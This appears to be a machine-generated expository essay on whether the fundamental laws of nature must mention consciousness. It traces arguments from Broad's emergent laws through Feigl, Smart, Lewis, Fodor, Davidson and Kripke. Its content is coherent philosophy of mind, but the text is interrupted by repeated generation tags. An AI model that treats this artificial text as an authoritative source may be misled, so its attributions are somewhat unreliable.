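# Must the Fundamental Laws of Nature Mention Consciousness?

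## What it means for a fundamental law to mention consciousness

The fundamental laws of nature are the ones that do not follow from any others. Physicists have several candidates, including the equations of quantum field theory and general relativity, and none of these contains a term for pain, the smell of coffee or any other conscious experience. Physicalists expect this to remain true, because they think everything that exists is either physical or completely determined by the physical facts. Their opponents hold that at least one fundamental law must connect physical states with experiences. The British philosopher C. D. Broad argued for laws of that kind in 1925, and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers revived the idea in the 1990s under the name "naturalistic dualism".

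Brain research alone will not settle whether the fundamental laws must mention consciousness. Neuroscientists could compile a complete table of which brain states go with which experiences, and both sides could accept every entry. The two sides could still disagree about whether the entries follow from physics, as the boiling point of water does, or from some simple rule that belongs among the fundamental laws.

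In the dispute over fundamental laws, "consciousness" means experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. There is something it is like to see a vivid green or feel a sharp pain, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. People also call someone conscious who is awake, or who can report what is in front of her and act on it. Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) classes explaining such abilities among the "easy problems", because it only requires finding a mechanism that performs them, even if that takes a century or two.

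### Basic laws and derived laws

A law is fundamental if it does not follow from other laws together with facts about how things are arranged. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, notes that philosophers often identify fundamental laws in this way, by whether they can be deduced from anything more basic. A law that does follow is derived. It may be reliable and more useful in practice, but a list of basic laws can leave it out.

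The ideal gas law, for example, states that PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant that converts degrees into units of energy. This law mentions temperature, but the laws that govern a single molecule do not, because a molecule has a mass, a position and a velocity, and no temperature. Yet the gas law follows from the motion of molecules.

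Take a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule of mass m flies at one wall with speed v<sub>x</sub> and bounces straight back, which gives the wall a push of 2mv<sub>x</sub>. It then crosses the box and returns, a trip of 2L, so it hits that wall once every 2L/v<sub>x</sub> seconds. Its average force on the wall is the push divided by the time, or mv<sub>x</sub>²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v<sub>x</sub>²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average. Since the molecules favour no direction, the average of v<sub>x</sub>² is a third of the average of v², and so

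PV = (2/3) N ⟨½mv²⟩.

The quantity in brackets is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, and the equation does not mention temperature. In the last step, Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* identifies temperature with the motion of the particles by the rule (3/2)kT = ⟨½mv²⟩. Substituting this into the equation gives PV = NkT. The derivation also needs some facts about arrangement, for instance that the spread of speeds in the gas no longer changes with time.

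This depends on identifying temperature with molecular motion, which is easy to defend. Temperature entered science as whatever makes the liquid in a thermometer rise and evens out when two bodies touch. Molecular motion does both, and mechanics explains how, so temperature has no remaining behaviour that would need its own law. The feeling of warmth on the skin does remain, but that is an experience. Chalmers makes the same reservation about water when he says that the physical facts about the world imply everything about it except, perhaps, how it appears to someone who perceives it.

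The question is whether every law that mentions experience can be derived from more basic laws that don't, as the gas law can be derived from the mechanics of molecules. Suppose that whenever a human brain is in a certain state, B, its owner feels pain. To show that this regularity is not a basic law, one would want to derive it from physics plus the arrangement of the neurons. Many physicalists reply that the pain is state B, or that it obtains in virtue of B, so no law is needed to connect them. The main dispute is whether they are justified in saying this, as physicists were in identifying a gas's temperature with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

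### How firmly the physical facts settle the rest

Physicalists usually state their view in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), by Daniel Stoljar, illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots on a grid. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but no two pictures could differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differed somewhere. For physicalists, the physical facts are like the dots, and everything else, including minds, is like the pattern.

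The word "cannot" in this definition can express either nomological or metaphysical necessity. Nomological necessity is the weaker sense and depends on the actual laws of nature. Under those laws, a stone released near the ground cannot hover, although it might under others. Metaphysical necessity holds in every possible world, whatever its laws, and it is the sense in which a square cannot lack extension in space.

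Chalmers accepts that experience supervenes on the physical in the weaker sense, so he agrees that a perfect copy of a brain in this world would have the matching experience. Physicalism requires the stronger sense. In Stoljar's formulation, physicalism is true of our world if any possible world that duplicates it physically duplicates it in every respect. Chalmers denies that our world meets this condition, because he thinks there could have been a zombie world, a physical duplicate of ours without any experience in it. He borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God has created all the physical processes and may still have more work to do. If so, a psychophysical law, one that connects physical states with experiences, would describe the extra work.

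Even the strong sense of "cannot" may not be enough to make physicalism true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Facts about the set whose only member is Socrates supervene on facts about Socrates with metaphysical necessity, yet a set is a different sort of thing from a man. Someone could likewise hold that experiences are wholly distinct from brain states even though no possible world contains one without the other. Few philosophers hold this position, called necessitation dualism, but it matters because a necessary connection between distinct things might itself be basic, and a complete list of principles would then have to include it.

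### Two ways for a physical description to be complete

A complete physical description of the world would give the position and motion of every particle, including those in the throat of a person saying "that hurts". The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, holds that physics already has a theory of roughly this kind for everyday conditions, with an equation that suffices to describe what human beings generally do. Such a description might leave out experience simply because it covers only the physical, much as a complete railway timetable leaves out the fares. Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, recommends this attitude to physicists, saying they need to care only about the aspects of the mind that affect how things move and can ignore the philosophers' dispute about the rest.

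That is good advice for physicists, but it doesn't settle whether the fundamental laws of nature must mention consciousness. If "complete" means complete about the physical, everyone can agree that a complete physical description need not mention experience, whatever they think about the fundamental laws.

The other reading is completeness about everything. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explains why physicalists have to accept it. They claim that the world is entirely physical, not just largely so, which commits them to saying that "complete physical knowledge is complete knowledge simpliciter". Suppose the physical account of our world left something out. Our world would then differ from a physically identical world whose physical account left nothing out. Since the two worlds agree on everything physical, our world would have to contain something nonphysical, and physicalism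 would be false. Jackson adds that the complete physical account has to settle all the facts about pain but need not use the word "pain". Similarly, in the case of the gas law, the mechanics of molecules does not use the word "temperature".

People confuse the two readings. *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the example of the physicist Steven Weinberg, who called the goal of physics a "theory of everything" but conceded in the same book that consciousness does not seem derivable from physical laws. Weinberg hoped that physics would at least explain the brain processes that accompany consciousness (its objective correlates). Under the first reading, that would be a great achievement. Under the second, which is the one in dispute, Chalmers is right that a theory explaining the correlates would not be a theory of everything unless the experiences also followed from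 it.

### What "physical" is allowed to mean

All this depends on what "physical" means, and the obvious definition, that physical things are the ones physics describes, faces a well-known difficulty. If "physics" means today's physics, physicalism is probably false simply because today's physics is probably incomplete. If it means future physics, nobody can yet say what physicalism claims, and future physicists might even list experience among their basic quantities, which would make physicalism true merely because of how they classified experience. Melnyk's *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism* (1997) introduced the name "Hempel's dilemma" for this problem, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. As Gyenis (2025) points out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Hempel himself was attacking a different idea, that the language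 of physics could serve as the one language of all science.

Some philosophers have tried defining the physical as the non-mental, which settles in advance that nothing mental is physical. Even if pain turned out to be a kind of nerve activity, it would not count as physical under this definition. Jessica Wilson's milder version requires only that nothing physical be fundamentally mental. Under her version, pain can be physical as long as it is not among the basic features of the world.

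Wilson's version comes close to what the question about laws needs, and that question can be stated with very little use of the disputed word. The question is whether any basic law, whoever discovers it and whatever they call their subject, contains a term for experience that nobody can replace in the way physicists replaced temperature. The philosopher Alyssa Ney imagines physicists in the year 3000 who have had to introduce irreducible mental entities into their theory. It is debatable whether someone who believed that theory would be a physicalist (Stoljar thinks plainly not), but the answer to the question about laws would be yes. The hard case, which panpsychists take seriously, is a world where the basic physical properties are themselves mental, so that a law about mass would concern experience without containing a term for it.

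### Where in a law experience could stand

A law that mentions experience could give it different roles. Here, P is the physical state of a system at some moment, and E is the experience that goes with it.

A fundamental law might mention experience only as an output. Each physical state P would then depend only on earlier physical states, and a separate law, E = f(P), would assign an experience E to each suitable physical state. Chalmers proposed laws of this form in 1995 as a supplement to physics that does not interfere with it. They are consistent with causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. On the usual understanding, they also lead to epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause no physical events. For example, the pain of a burn would not help cause someone to pull their hand away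 from the flame.

Experience might instead be an input, so that later P depends on both P and E. Carroll gives a possible form for such a law, although he doubts that one exists. In quantum mechanics, each possible outcome a of a measurement has an amplitude ψ<sub>a</sub>, a number that gives the outcome's probability as |ψ<sub>a</sub>|². A law with experience as an input might replace this rule with p(a) = f(ψ<sub>a</sub>, M<sub>a</sub>), where M<sub>a</sub> stands for some mental aspect of the situation. If M<sub>a</sub> is not physical and affects the probabilities, the physical state alone no longer fixes them, and causal closure fails.

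A law of this second kind is incomplete because it leaves open where the experiences come from. Carroll asks for the missing account of what the mental aspects are and how they change. The effects of a glass of wine or a blow to the head suggest that experience depends on the brain rather than following its own separate principles. Those who want experience to act on matter therefore mostly make it both an output of the laws, with E = f(P), and an input, with later P depending on P and E together. Chalmers describes this view, interactionism, as one on which the psychophysical laws run in both directions.

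### The laws of experimental psychology

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates stimuli to sensations, has had laws since the nineteenth century. Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference a person can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about 20 grams when the weights are around a kilogram. Gustav Fechner treated each just noticeable difference as an equal unit of sensation and derived a logarithmic rule, S = c log(I/I₀), where S is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect, and c is a constant. Under this rule, each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation.

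Nobody in the dispute proposes this as a basic law of nature. It holds only approximately, over a middle range of intensities, and it depends on how eyes, ears and skin are built. In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, McGinn makes a similar but more general point. A strict law, such as Newton's law of gravitation, has no exceptions. But a stimulus produces a percept through an elaborate process of interpretation that can break down, vary between people or produce illusions, so he concludes that no strict law leads from stimulus to percept. This argument is convincing about stimuli, but it does not obviously apply to a law that starts from the state of the brain after this processing, which is where defenders of basic psychophysical laws would place theirs.

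Both sides regard the Weber-Fechner rule as derived, but they disagree about what it derives from. Physicalists think the facts about receptors and neurons are enough, because they hold that sensations are nothing over and above what neurons do. Chalmers thinks the neural facts explain why the brain's response grows as it does, but that a further law has to link that response to a felt intensity. He also regards his own broader generalisations as derived. One is that a person is conscious of whatever information the brain makes available for speech and action. He compares it to the principles of thermodynamics, which hold at a high level and rest on something simpler.

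## From Broad's emergent laws to Smart's objection, 1925 to 1959

In 1925, when Broad published *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, nobody could explain from physics why hydrogen and oxygen combine, or why the result is water. Broad treated such cases as possible limits on what the laws of physics can explain. He began with the opposite ideal, Pure Mechanism, in which there is one kind of particle, one law governs how any two particles affect each other, and one rule gives the joint effect of many. Newton's theory of gravitation comes close, because the inverse-square law covers each pair of bodies, and the pull of several bodies on another is the vector sum of their separate pulls. In a purely mechanical world, every other law would be derived, as the gas law is.

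Broad's alternative was emergence. In his sense, the characteristic properties of a whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C on their own and in other wholes. Such properties may still depend entirely on the parts. Silver and chlorine combined in the right way always give silver chloride, with its usual properties. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, "an unique and ultimate law" connected the compound with its elements. This law was neither an instance of a general law for all compounds nor a combination of one law for silver compounds and another for chlorine compounds. Chemists could learn it only by examining silver chloride.

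By contrast, someone who had never seen a clock could predict how it will run from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Broad pointed out that this requires knowing both how each part behaves alone and a rule for combining the effects, which is separate information. Two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may not deliver the sum when both are open, since they may share a pipe. Physicists learned by experiment that forces add as vectors. They could safely apply this rule to a new machine because it had held for very different kinds of wholes, whereas chemists had no comparable rule for new compounds.

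Broad called a law "trans-ordinal" if it joins one level of complexity to the next in this irreducible way. He saw nothing unscientific in such laws. Scientists can discover one only after observing an example of the higher-level thing, but they can then use it for predictions and experiments like any other law. Nor did he want to add a special ingredient to matter; an emergent law requires only the ordinary parts, suitably arranged. The biologist Hans Driesch had explained life by an "entelechy", a nonmaterial component of living bodies. Broad found this unsatisfactory, partly because nobody had ever isolated an entelechy or transferred one from a living man to a corpse.

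### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad's most familiar examples of emergence come from chemistry, but he did not claim that chemical properties are emergent. He admitted that they might follow from the structure of atoms, and his argument about smell begins by granting that they do.

Broad assumed, for the sake of argument, that all atoms consist of charged particles that obey the same laws in every combination. He then imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms, but had never come across ammonia. The archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the product has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could also predict certain changes that ammonia would cause in the mucous membrane and the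 olfactory nerves. But he could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, still less that it would be ammonia's pungent smell, without smelling ammonia himself or being told. Broad concluded that the law connecting microscopic structure with smell must be emergent, even if the whole of chemistry is mechanical.

Broad was more confident about smells than about chemical properties because an apparently emergent law of chemistry or biology might reflect only human ignorance. Breathing, for instance, is a movement, and people can already deduce the movements of some complicated wholes, such as clocks. Someone who knew more about the body's microscopic structure, or was better at mathematics, might be able to deduce breathing too. The archangel already has all that knowledge and skill, so a lack of either cannot explain why he is unable to deduce the smell.

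Broad supported this with a contrast between motions and colours. Anyone who understands space and motion can describe a movement that nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and velocity. But someone who has never seen sky-blue could not form the idea of it by reflecting on colour in general or on other shades. So even someone who knew that colour always accompanies a certain type of vibration could not predict which vibration goes with sky-blue.

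This contrast proves less than Broad wanted. It suggests that the archangel lacks the idea of the smell, and nobody can deduce a conclusion they cannot state. A better test would be an archangel who has smelled ammonia and many other things but has never learned which substance gave which smell. If he still could not tell from ammonia's structure how it smells, the cause would not be a missing idea. Broad's claim is plausible in this version too. But his argument has another gap, because he infers an extra law directly from the failed deduction. The smell might be a physical process that the archangel already knows under another description. He would then lack a way of thinking about that process, and no extra law would be needed.

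Broad called the laws for colours, smells and the like "trans-physical", and thought there must be at least one for each irreducibly different kind of sense-quality. He included temperature, which is right only if it means felt heat. He also tried not to rely on any one theory of perception. A red pillar box might really be red, be red only while someone is looking, or merely seem red. If it merely seems red, the laws have to cover the conditions under which things seem red to someone. Broad thought these included physical conditions in the object, the eye and the brain, and an unknown mental factor he labelled x. Such a law differs from one of the form E = f(P), in which the physical state alone fixes the experience.

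### What quantum mechanics changed

Two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. They started from two protons and two electrons, assumed only the electrical forces among them and the general quantum rules for electrons, and calculated the system's energy at different distances between the protons. If the electrons have opposite spins, the energy falls as the atoms approach, reaches a minimum, and rises when they come closer still. The atoms therefore form a chemical bond, settling near the distance with the lowest energy. The calculated bond was weaker than the measured one, but later calculations matched the measurement.

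The same equation describes two hydrogen atoms when they are far apart and when they form a molecule, so the bond does not need a law of its own. Broad had treated chemical laws as ultimate because no general rule of composition covered them. Now there was such a rule, although nobody could carry out the calculation for most substances.

Philosophers of chemistry still argue about how much can be derived in this way. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri 2024) describes a long-standing problem about compounds that have the same atoms in different structures. Such compounds share a single Hamiltonian, the expression for total energy from which a quantum calculation starts. For example, acetone and propionaldehyde, a pair that Broad used, both have three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom per molecule. The Hamiltonian alone does not settle which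 of the two is present, and chemists usually supply the structure by fixing the positions of the nuclei. Some philosophers conclude that molecular structure is emergent. But a derived law may use facts about how things are arranged, and the positions of the nuclei seem to be such facts. The problem also concerns only where the parts of a molecule are, so solving it would not enable the archangel to predict how ammonia smells.

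It is less clear that quantum mechanics ended emergentism as a movement. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that scientific advances, not philosophical mistakes, brought down what he called British emergentism, a tradition running from John Stuart Mill in 1843 to Broad. Hilbert and Sartenaer reply in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that they found no evidence that anyone at the time treated quantum mechanics as a refutation. Some even welcomed it as support. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler, speaking at Harvard in 1926, listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were recognising emergence. In 1933 the physicist Niels Bohr compared the existence of life to the quantum of action, treating life as an elementary fact from which biology has to start.

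In Hilbert and Sartenaer's account, it was philosophers who damaged emergentism. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergentists had no stable position between materialism and dualism. Other critics complained that Broad had no good reason to contrast the laws of motion with those of chemistry, since people learn both from experience. This was unfair to Broad, who had said himself that nobody could deduce the vector rule in advance. He was contrasting a rule that carries over to new wholes with a law that covers one substance. But opinion had turned against emergentism anyway. The logical empiricists wanted philosophy to meet scientific standards and hoped to show that the sciences form a unity. They had little patience with the emergentist Samuel Alexander's advice to accept new qualities with "natural piety".

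Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about the 1920s and 1930s, but the status of experience does not depend on who is right. Broad had already granted the archangel everything that a finished quantum chemistry could supply, and argued that it still could not predict the smell of ammonia. The new chemistry did make a basic law about experience more unusual. In 1925 it could have been one emergent law among many. By the 1950s, laws about experience looked like the only emergent laws left to anyone who expected physics to explain biology as it had explained chemistry.

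### Feigl's danglers

Herbert Feigl (1958) named these leftover laws "nomological danglers" in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group at the centre of logical empiricism, but unlike many of its members he thought the mind-body problem was more than a confusion about words.

He had in mind the laws that an epiphenomenalist needs. Most laws of nature form a network. For example, an electric current produces a magnetic field, the field turns a compass needle, and physicists can check for the field in several other ways. A psychophysical law leads from a brain process to a pain, but the epiphenomenalist holds that the pain causes nothing, so the law is connected to the network at only one end.

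Feigl found such laws peculiar in two respects. Any number of observers could in principle confirm that the brain process has occurred, but only the person in pain can directly confirm the pain. Other people have to infer it from her behaviour or her brain, and if epiphenomenalism is true, that evidence would be the same without the pain. He also thought these laws would never follow from the rest of science, however much anyone enriched physics or biology. Broad would have agreed, but he had not considered this a defect.

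Psychophysical laws can still be tested, despite the point about evidence. Feigl mentions an imaginary instrument, the autocerebroscope, with which someone could watch her own brain while having the experiences that go with its activity. She could confirm in her own case that the brain process and the experience occur together as the law predicts, and other people could repeat the test on themselves. Similarly, if a doctor says that lancing an abscess will hurt, the patient finds out whether it does. But no second person can directly observe the same pain. One could require basic laws to relate only things that several people can observe, but that seems to be a rule of scientific method, and nature need not conform to it.

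Feigl also discussed a case much like the archangel's. Suppose that scientists in the 1950s could foresee the chemical structure of a perfume that someone would make in Paris in 1995, along with its effects on the nose and brain. Feigl thought they could predict something about the fragrance, for instance whether people would find it closer to Chanel No. 5 or to Nuit d'Amour. But they would need enough laws connecting brain processes with smells to interpolate between known cases. This concedes a good deal to Broad, because the prediction then depends on the laws whose status is in dispute. Feigl allowed that an entirely new sense would be harder. If all human beings had been blind and then gained sight, earlier scientists might have foreseen everything people would do and say about colours. He thought these scientists would have lacked acquaintance with the colours, a diagnosis that philosophers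 took up again in the 1980s in response to Jackson's story of Mary.

A law does not dangle if the experience affects the brain. Broad had allowed for this, since he held that an event with both physical and mental characteristics might produce its effects through either kind or both. Feigl thought the evidence was against any such interaction. His complaint therefore applies to dualists who accept causal closure and treat experience only as an effect.

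### Smart's two objections

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher at Adelaide, borrowed Feigl's phrase the following year. *Sensations and Brain Processes* (Smart 1959) defends the view that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is reporting a brain process. Smart's main motive was Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than one needs. He thought it was no use for a physicalist to say merely that sensations are correlated with brain processes, because that already counts them as two things. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but cannot correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself.

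Smart applied the word "danglers" to the sensations, whereas Feigl had applied it to the laws. Smart made two separate objections, saying that he could believe neither in the danglers nor in the laws by which they would dangle.

The progress of science led Smart to disbelieve in nonphysical sensations. Scientists were increasingly able to explain organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and he expected them to explain human behaviour the same way. He thought biology stands to physics roughly as radio engineering stands to electromagnetism. Biology applies the known laws to particular arrangements and adds no basic laws of its own. He found it "frankly unbelievable" that everything should be explicable in this way except the occurrence of sensations.

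Smart's argument is an induction from past successes, and the decline of emergence in chemistry made it much stronger than it would have been in 1925. But nearly all those successes explain what things do, such as how atoms bond or how hearts beat. They are good evidence that physics can explain why a person with an after-image says that she has one. They are evidence about the experience itself only if having an experience is also a matter of what something does. Broad denied this when he said that the archangel could explain what happens in the nose but not the smell. Smart himself called the passage "largely a confession of faith".

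Feigl was never as troubled by danglers as Smart. In a postscript written in 1967, he recalled that Smart had tried in many discussions to convince him that Feigl's version of the identity theory did not need them. Feigl agreed that they would not appear in a finished science, but thought them "metaphysically quite innocuous". He also recalled asking Albert Einstein in 1954 whether a perfect physical description of the universe would leave out the qualities of experience. Einstein replied that without this "internal illumination" the world would be nothing but a pile of dirt. Feigl took this to suggest that the physical description would be complete in one way and incomplete in another, and he admitted that stating this clearly was the hardest task for an identity theorist.

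Smart also objected to the psychophysical laws themselves. People sometimes asked him why there could not be new kinds of psychophysical laws, just as the laws of electricity and magnetism had been new relative to Newtonian mechanics. Smart granted that physicists would probably discover new types of ultimate laws, but he expected those laws to relate simple constituents, such as whatever particles physicists then regard as basic. The laws of electromagnetism do this, since a single electron has a charge. A psychophysical law would have to relate a sensation to perhaps billions of neurons, and a vastly larger number of particles, arranged as if to form a complicated feedback mechanism. Such ultimate laws, he wrote, would be "like nothing so far known in science".

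Someone willing to believe in nonphysical sensations could still share this worry. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the physical side of the law has to be a whole configuration of neurons rather than some simpler feature of brains, which later defenders of psychophysical laws deny. The second is that basic laws always concern simple things. Broad had seen no reason to believe this, and in 1925 he could point to silver chloride as an exception. By 1959 he would have struggled to find an uncontroversial one, so Smart's expectation was reasonable. But Smart was generalising from laws that physicists found by studying how matter behaves, and it is hard to say how much those laws reveal about the form of a law for experience.

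At the end of his paper Smart argued from parsimony against epiphenomenalism as a whole. He thought no conceivable experiment could decide between it and materialism, and he compared epiphenomenalism with the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that the earth came into existence about 4000 BC, with cliffs already eroded and fossils already in the right layers of rock. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained, including the shapes of pterodactyl bones. Smart thought that dualists, too, must take a large number of irreducible psychophysical laws on trust.

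The comparison is fair as a criticism of Broad, who wanted at least one law for every kind of sense-quality. It would have less force against a dualist who needed only a few general laws, and Smart did not show that such a dualism was impossible. He also argued that parsimony favours the brain-process theory provided that no cogent philosophical argument compels anyone to be a dualist and that both theories fit the facts equally well. Geologists could dismiss Gosse because they had another explanation of the bones. The brain-process theory has a similar advantage only if it can account for experience, and Broad had used the archangel to argue that no purely mechanical theory could.

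Occam's razor also cannot settle the matter alone. It is a rule against unnecessary assumptions, but both sides accept that people feel pain, and dualists don't assume it in order to explain something else. The two sides disagree over whether pain is anything more than a brain process. Smart therefore had to show that a sensation could simply be a brain process, and he spent most of his paper answering objections to that claim.

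## The identity theory and its critics, 1959 to 1983

If Smart was right that a sensation is a brain process, no basic law has to connect the two. Pain and brain state B would be one thing under two names, and a thing cannot be correlated with itself. Smart's example was the burglar Bill Sikes, who cannot be correlated with Bill Sikes. "Pain accompanies brain state B" would therefore not even be a derived law like the gas law.

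Philosophers call a statement such as "a creature is in pain if and only if it is in state B" a bridge law, because it joins the vocabulary of one science to that of another. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, pointed out that such statements can be read as reporting an identity, or as reporting only that two properties go together as a matter of law. The second reading is consistent with dualism.

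Experiments will not decide between the readings, and Smart had relied on simplicity to do so. David Lewis thought physicalists could do better.

### Lewis's argument from causal roles

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, argued that anyone who expects physical events to have purely physical explanations is committed to identifying experiences with brain states, whether or not this makes for a simpler theory. He held that an experience is by definition whatever state has certain typical causes and effects. Pain, for example, typically results from injury and leads to wincing and attempts to make it stop. He also assumed that physics can in principle explain every physical event without appeal to anything nonphysical. Wincing is a physical event, so the state that typically produces it must be physical too, and the only plausible candidates are brain states. Pain is therefore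 the brain state that has those causes and effects.

Lewis compared this with a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that results from setting the combination and that lets the lock open with a gentle pull. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. For these locks, then, being unlocked is having the slots lined up, and nobody would look for a further law to connect the two.

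Lewis allowed that brain states might have nonphysical effects, even effects perfectly correlated with them by a causal law, as long as these did nothing to the physical world. He denied only that such effects would be experiences. A nonphysical accompaniment of pain would be like a machine's "power on" light, which may shine whenever the current flows but does not drive the motor. It would not make anyone wince, so it would not be pain, and Lewis saw no reason to believe in it.

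All this depends on the claim that causal role defines an experience, which Lewis said he did not offer to prove. The claim has the odd consequence that epiphenomenalism contradicts itself. Someone who thinks that pain has no effects may well be mistaken, but does not seem to be talking nonsense like someone who describes a married bachelor. Causes and effects are certainly part of what people mean by "pain", but Lewis needed them to be enough to define it, and his critics replied that pain is also a feeling.

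### One role, many mechanisms

Other physicalists objected that the same mental state can have very different physical bases. Philosophers at the time used "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for whatever happens in the human nervous system during pain. An alien with a nervous system made of hydraulic valves might react to injury just as people do, but if pain is C-fibre firing, the alien cannot be in pain.

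Fodor made the general point with money. Economists can state laws about monetary exchange, such as Gresham's law, which is roughly that bad money drives out good. Every exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. A bridge statement for economics or psychology would therefore look like this:

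S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Here S is the economic or psychological kind, and each P is one of the physical kinds that can underlie it. The list of P's would also have to include every system that the laws of nature permit. Fodor credits Hilary Putnam with emphasising that if automata can share a creature's psychology at all, they could be made of practically anything.

Fodor denied that such a list could appear in a law. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, though it is true. This is a problem for identity theorists who equate pain with one type of brain state. It is just as serious for a dualist who wants a basic law linking brain states to consciousness, because a law with an open-ended list of nerves, valves and other things would be even more complicated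 than the laws Smart described. The dualist has to find something that all these systems share.

Functionalists say that the shared feature is the causal role, and that being in pain is just having some state or other that fills it. Lewis, by contrast, identified pain in human beings with the brain state that fills the role. People often compare the functionalist view to a program that can run on different hardware. Each particular pain may still be a physical event, as Fodor thought, but psychological kinds need not match physical kinds.

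This requires no new law. Physics and the way the parts fit together determine that C-fibres or valves play the role, as with the lock. Given what pain is, it follows that a creature in such a state is in pain. The long list of mechanisms is not a problem, because it doesn't have to be a law.

The weak point is again the claim that a mental state is nothing more than its functional role. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) recounts Ned Block's example in which the entire nation of China satisfies the functional description of someone in pain. It seems possible that nothing in this case would feel pain. If that is a real possibility, functional organisation does not determine who feels pain, and a law of nature might have to do so. Few people have reliable intuitions about a system of that size, so the example alone is weak evidence. But some functionalists were worried enough to propose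 a compromise, in which functional organisation determines whether a creature is conscious and its physical make-up determines how a particular experience feels. This brings back the identity of mental and physical types, but only for how experiences feel.

### Davidson's case against strict laws

Donald Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that mental events are physical because no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. A strict law, in his sense, covers everything that could prevent the effect, so any exception would be pure chance.

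Davidson had three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. Whoever sank the battleship *Bismarck* did so partly through perceptions, calculations and decisions.
2. When one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair, though perhaps only under descriptions that nobody knows.
3. No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain events described in mental terms.

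Suppose a decision causes an arm to move. By premise 2, a strict law covers the two events, and by premise 3 that law cannot use mental terms. Davidson thought it must use physical terms, since only physics can be expected to provide a closed system of laws. The decision therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism, "anomalous" meaning that mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict law.

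Davidson's reason for premise 3 was that people can attribute beliefs and desires only as parts of a whole that makes sense. For example, answering "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars can indicate that someone believes it, but only if he understands English, meant to answer and took the question as a question. A definition of the belief purely in terms of behaviour would need to add such conditions, and each would bring in another mental term. Interpreters also revise what they attribute to a person so as to find him reasonably consistent, and nothing in physics corresponds to this demand for rationality. A strict law that tied a belief to a brain state would take no account of it. Davidson admitted that these considerations were not a proof.

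Davidson's principles of rationality apply to beliefs, desires and intentions. Pains do not have to cohere with a person's opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, the theory does not address pains and tickles, which nonrational animals presumably have too. Davidson's test of the mental does include pains, but only through contrived descriptions. By the same test, a collision of two distant stars is a mental event if it happens just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk.

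Denying strict laws is also different from denying that experience needs a basic law. McGinn compares psychology with the survival of sharks, which depends on the temperature of the sea through plankton, sardines and tuna. No strict law links temperature to shark numbers, because too much can interfere along the way, but we can't infer from this whether sharks are physical. Davidson's reasoning would count against naturalistic dualists if it extended to pain, because their basic laws are supposed to be strict, but it does not extend that far. Davidson also accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical, but he did not explain why. For experiences, a dualist would reply that a basic law makes it so.

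### Why pain is not like heat

Lewis had described the identity of experiences with brain states as holding "not necessarily but as a matter of fact". Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that such an identity must be necessary if it holds at all. "The inventor of bifocals" picks out Benjamin Franklin, but Franklin might never have invented anything. Kripke called terms like "heat" and "molecular motion" rigid designators because each picks out the same phenomenon in every possible situation. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, they do so in every situation where it exists. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" also seem to be rigid, so if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could have existed without the other.

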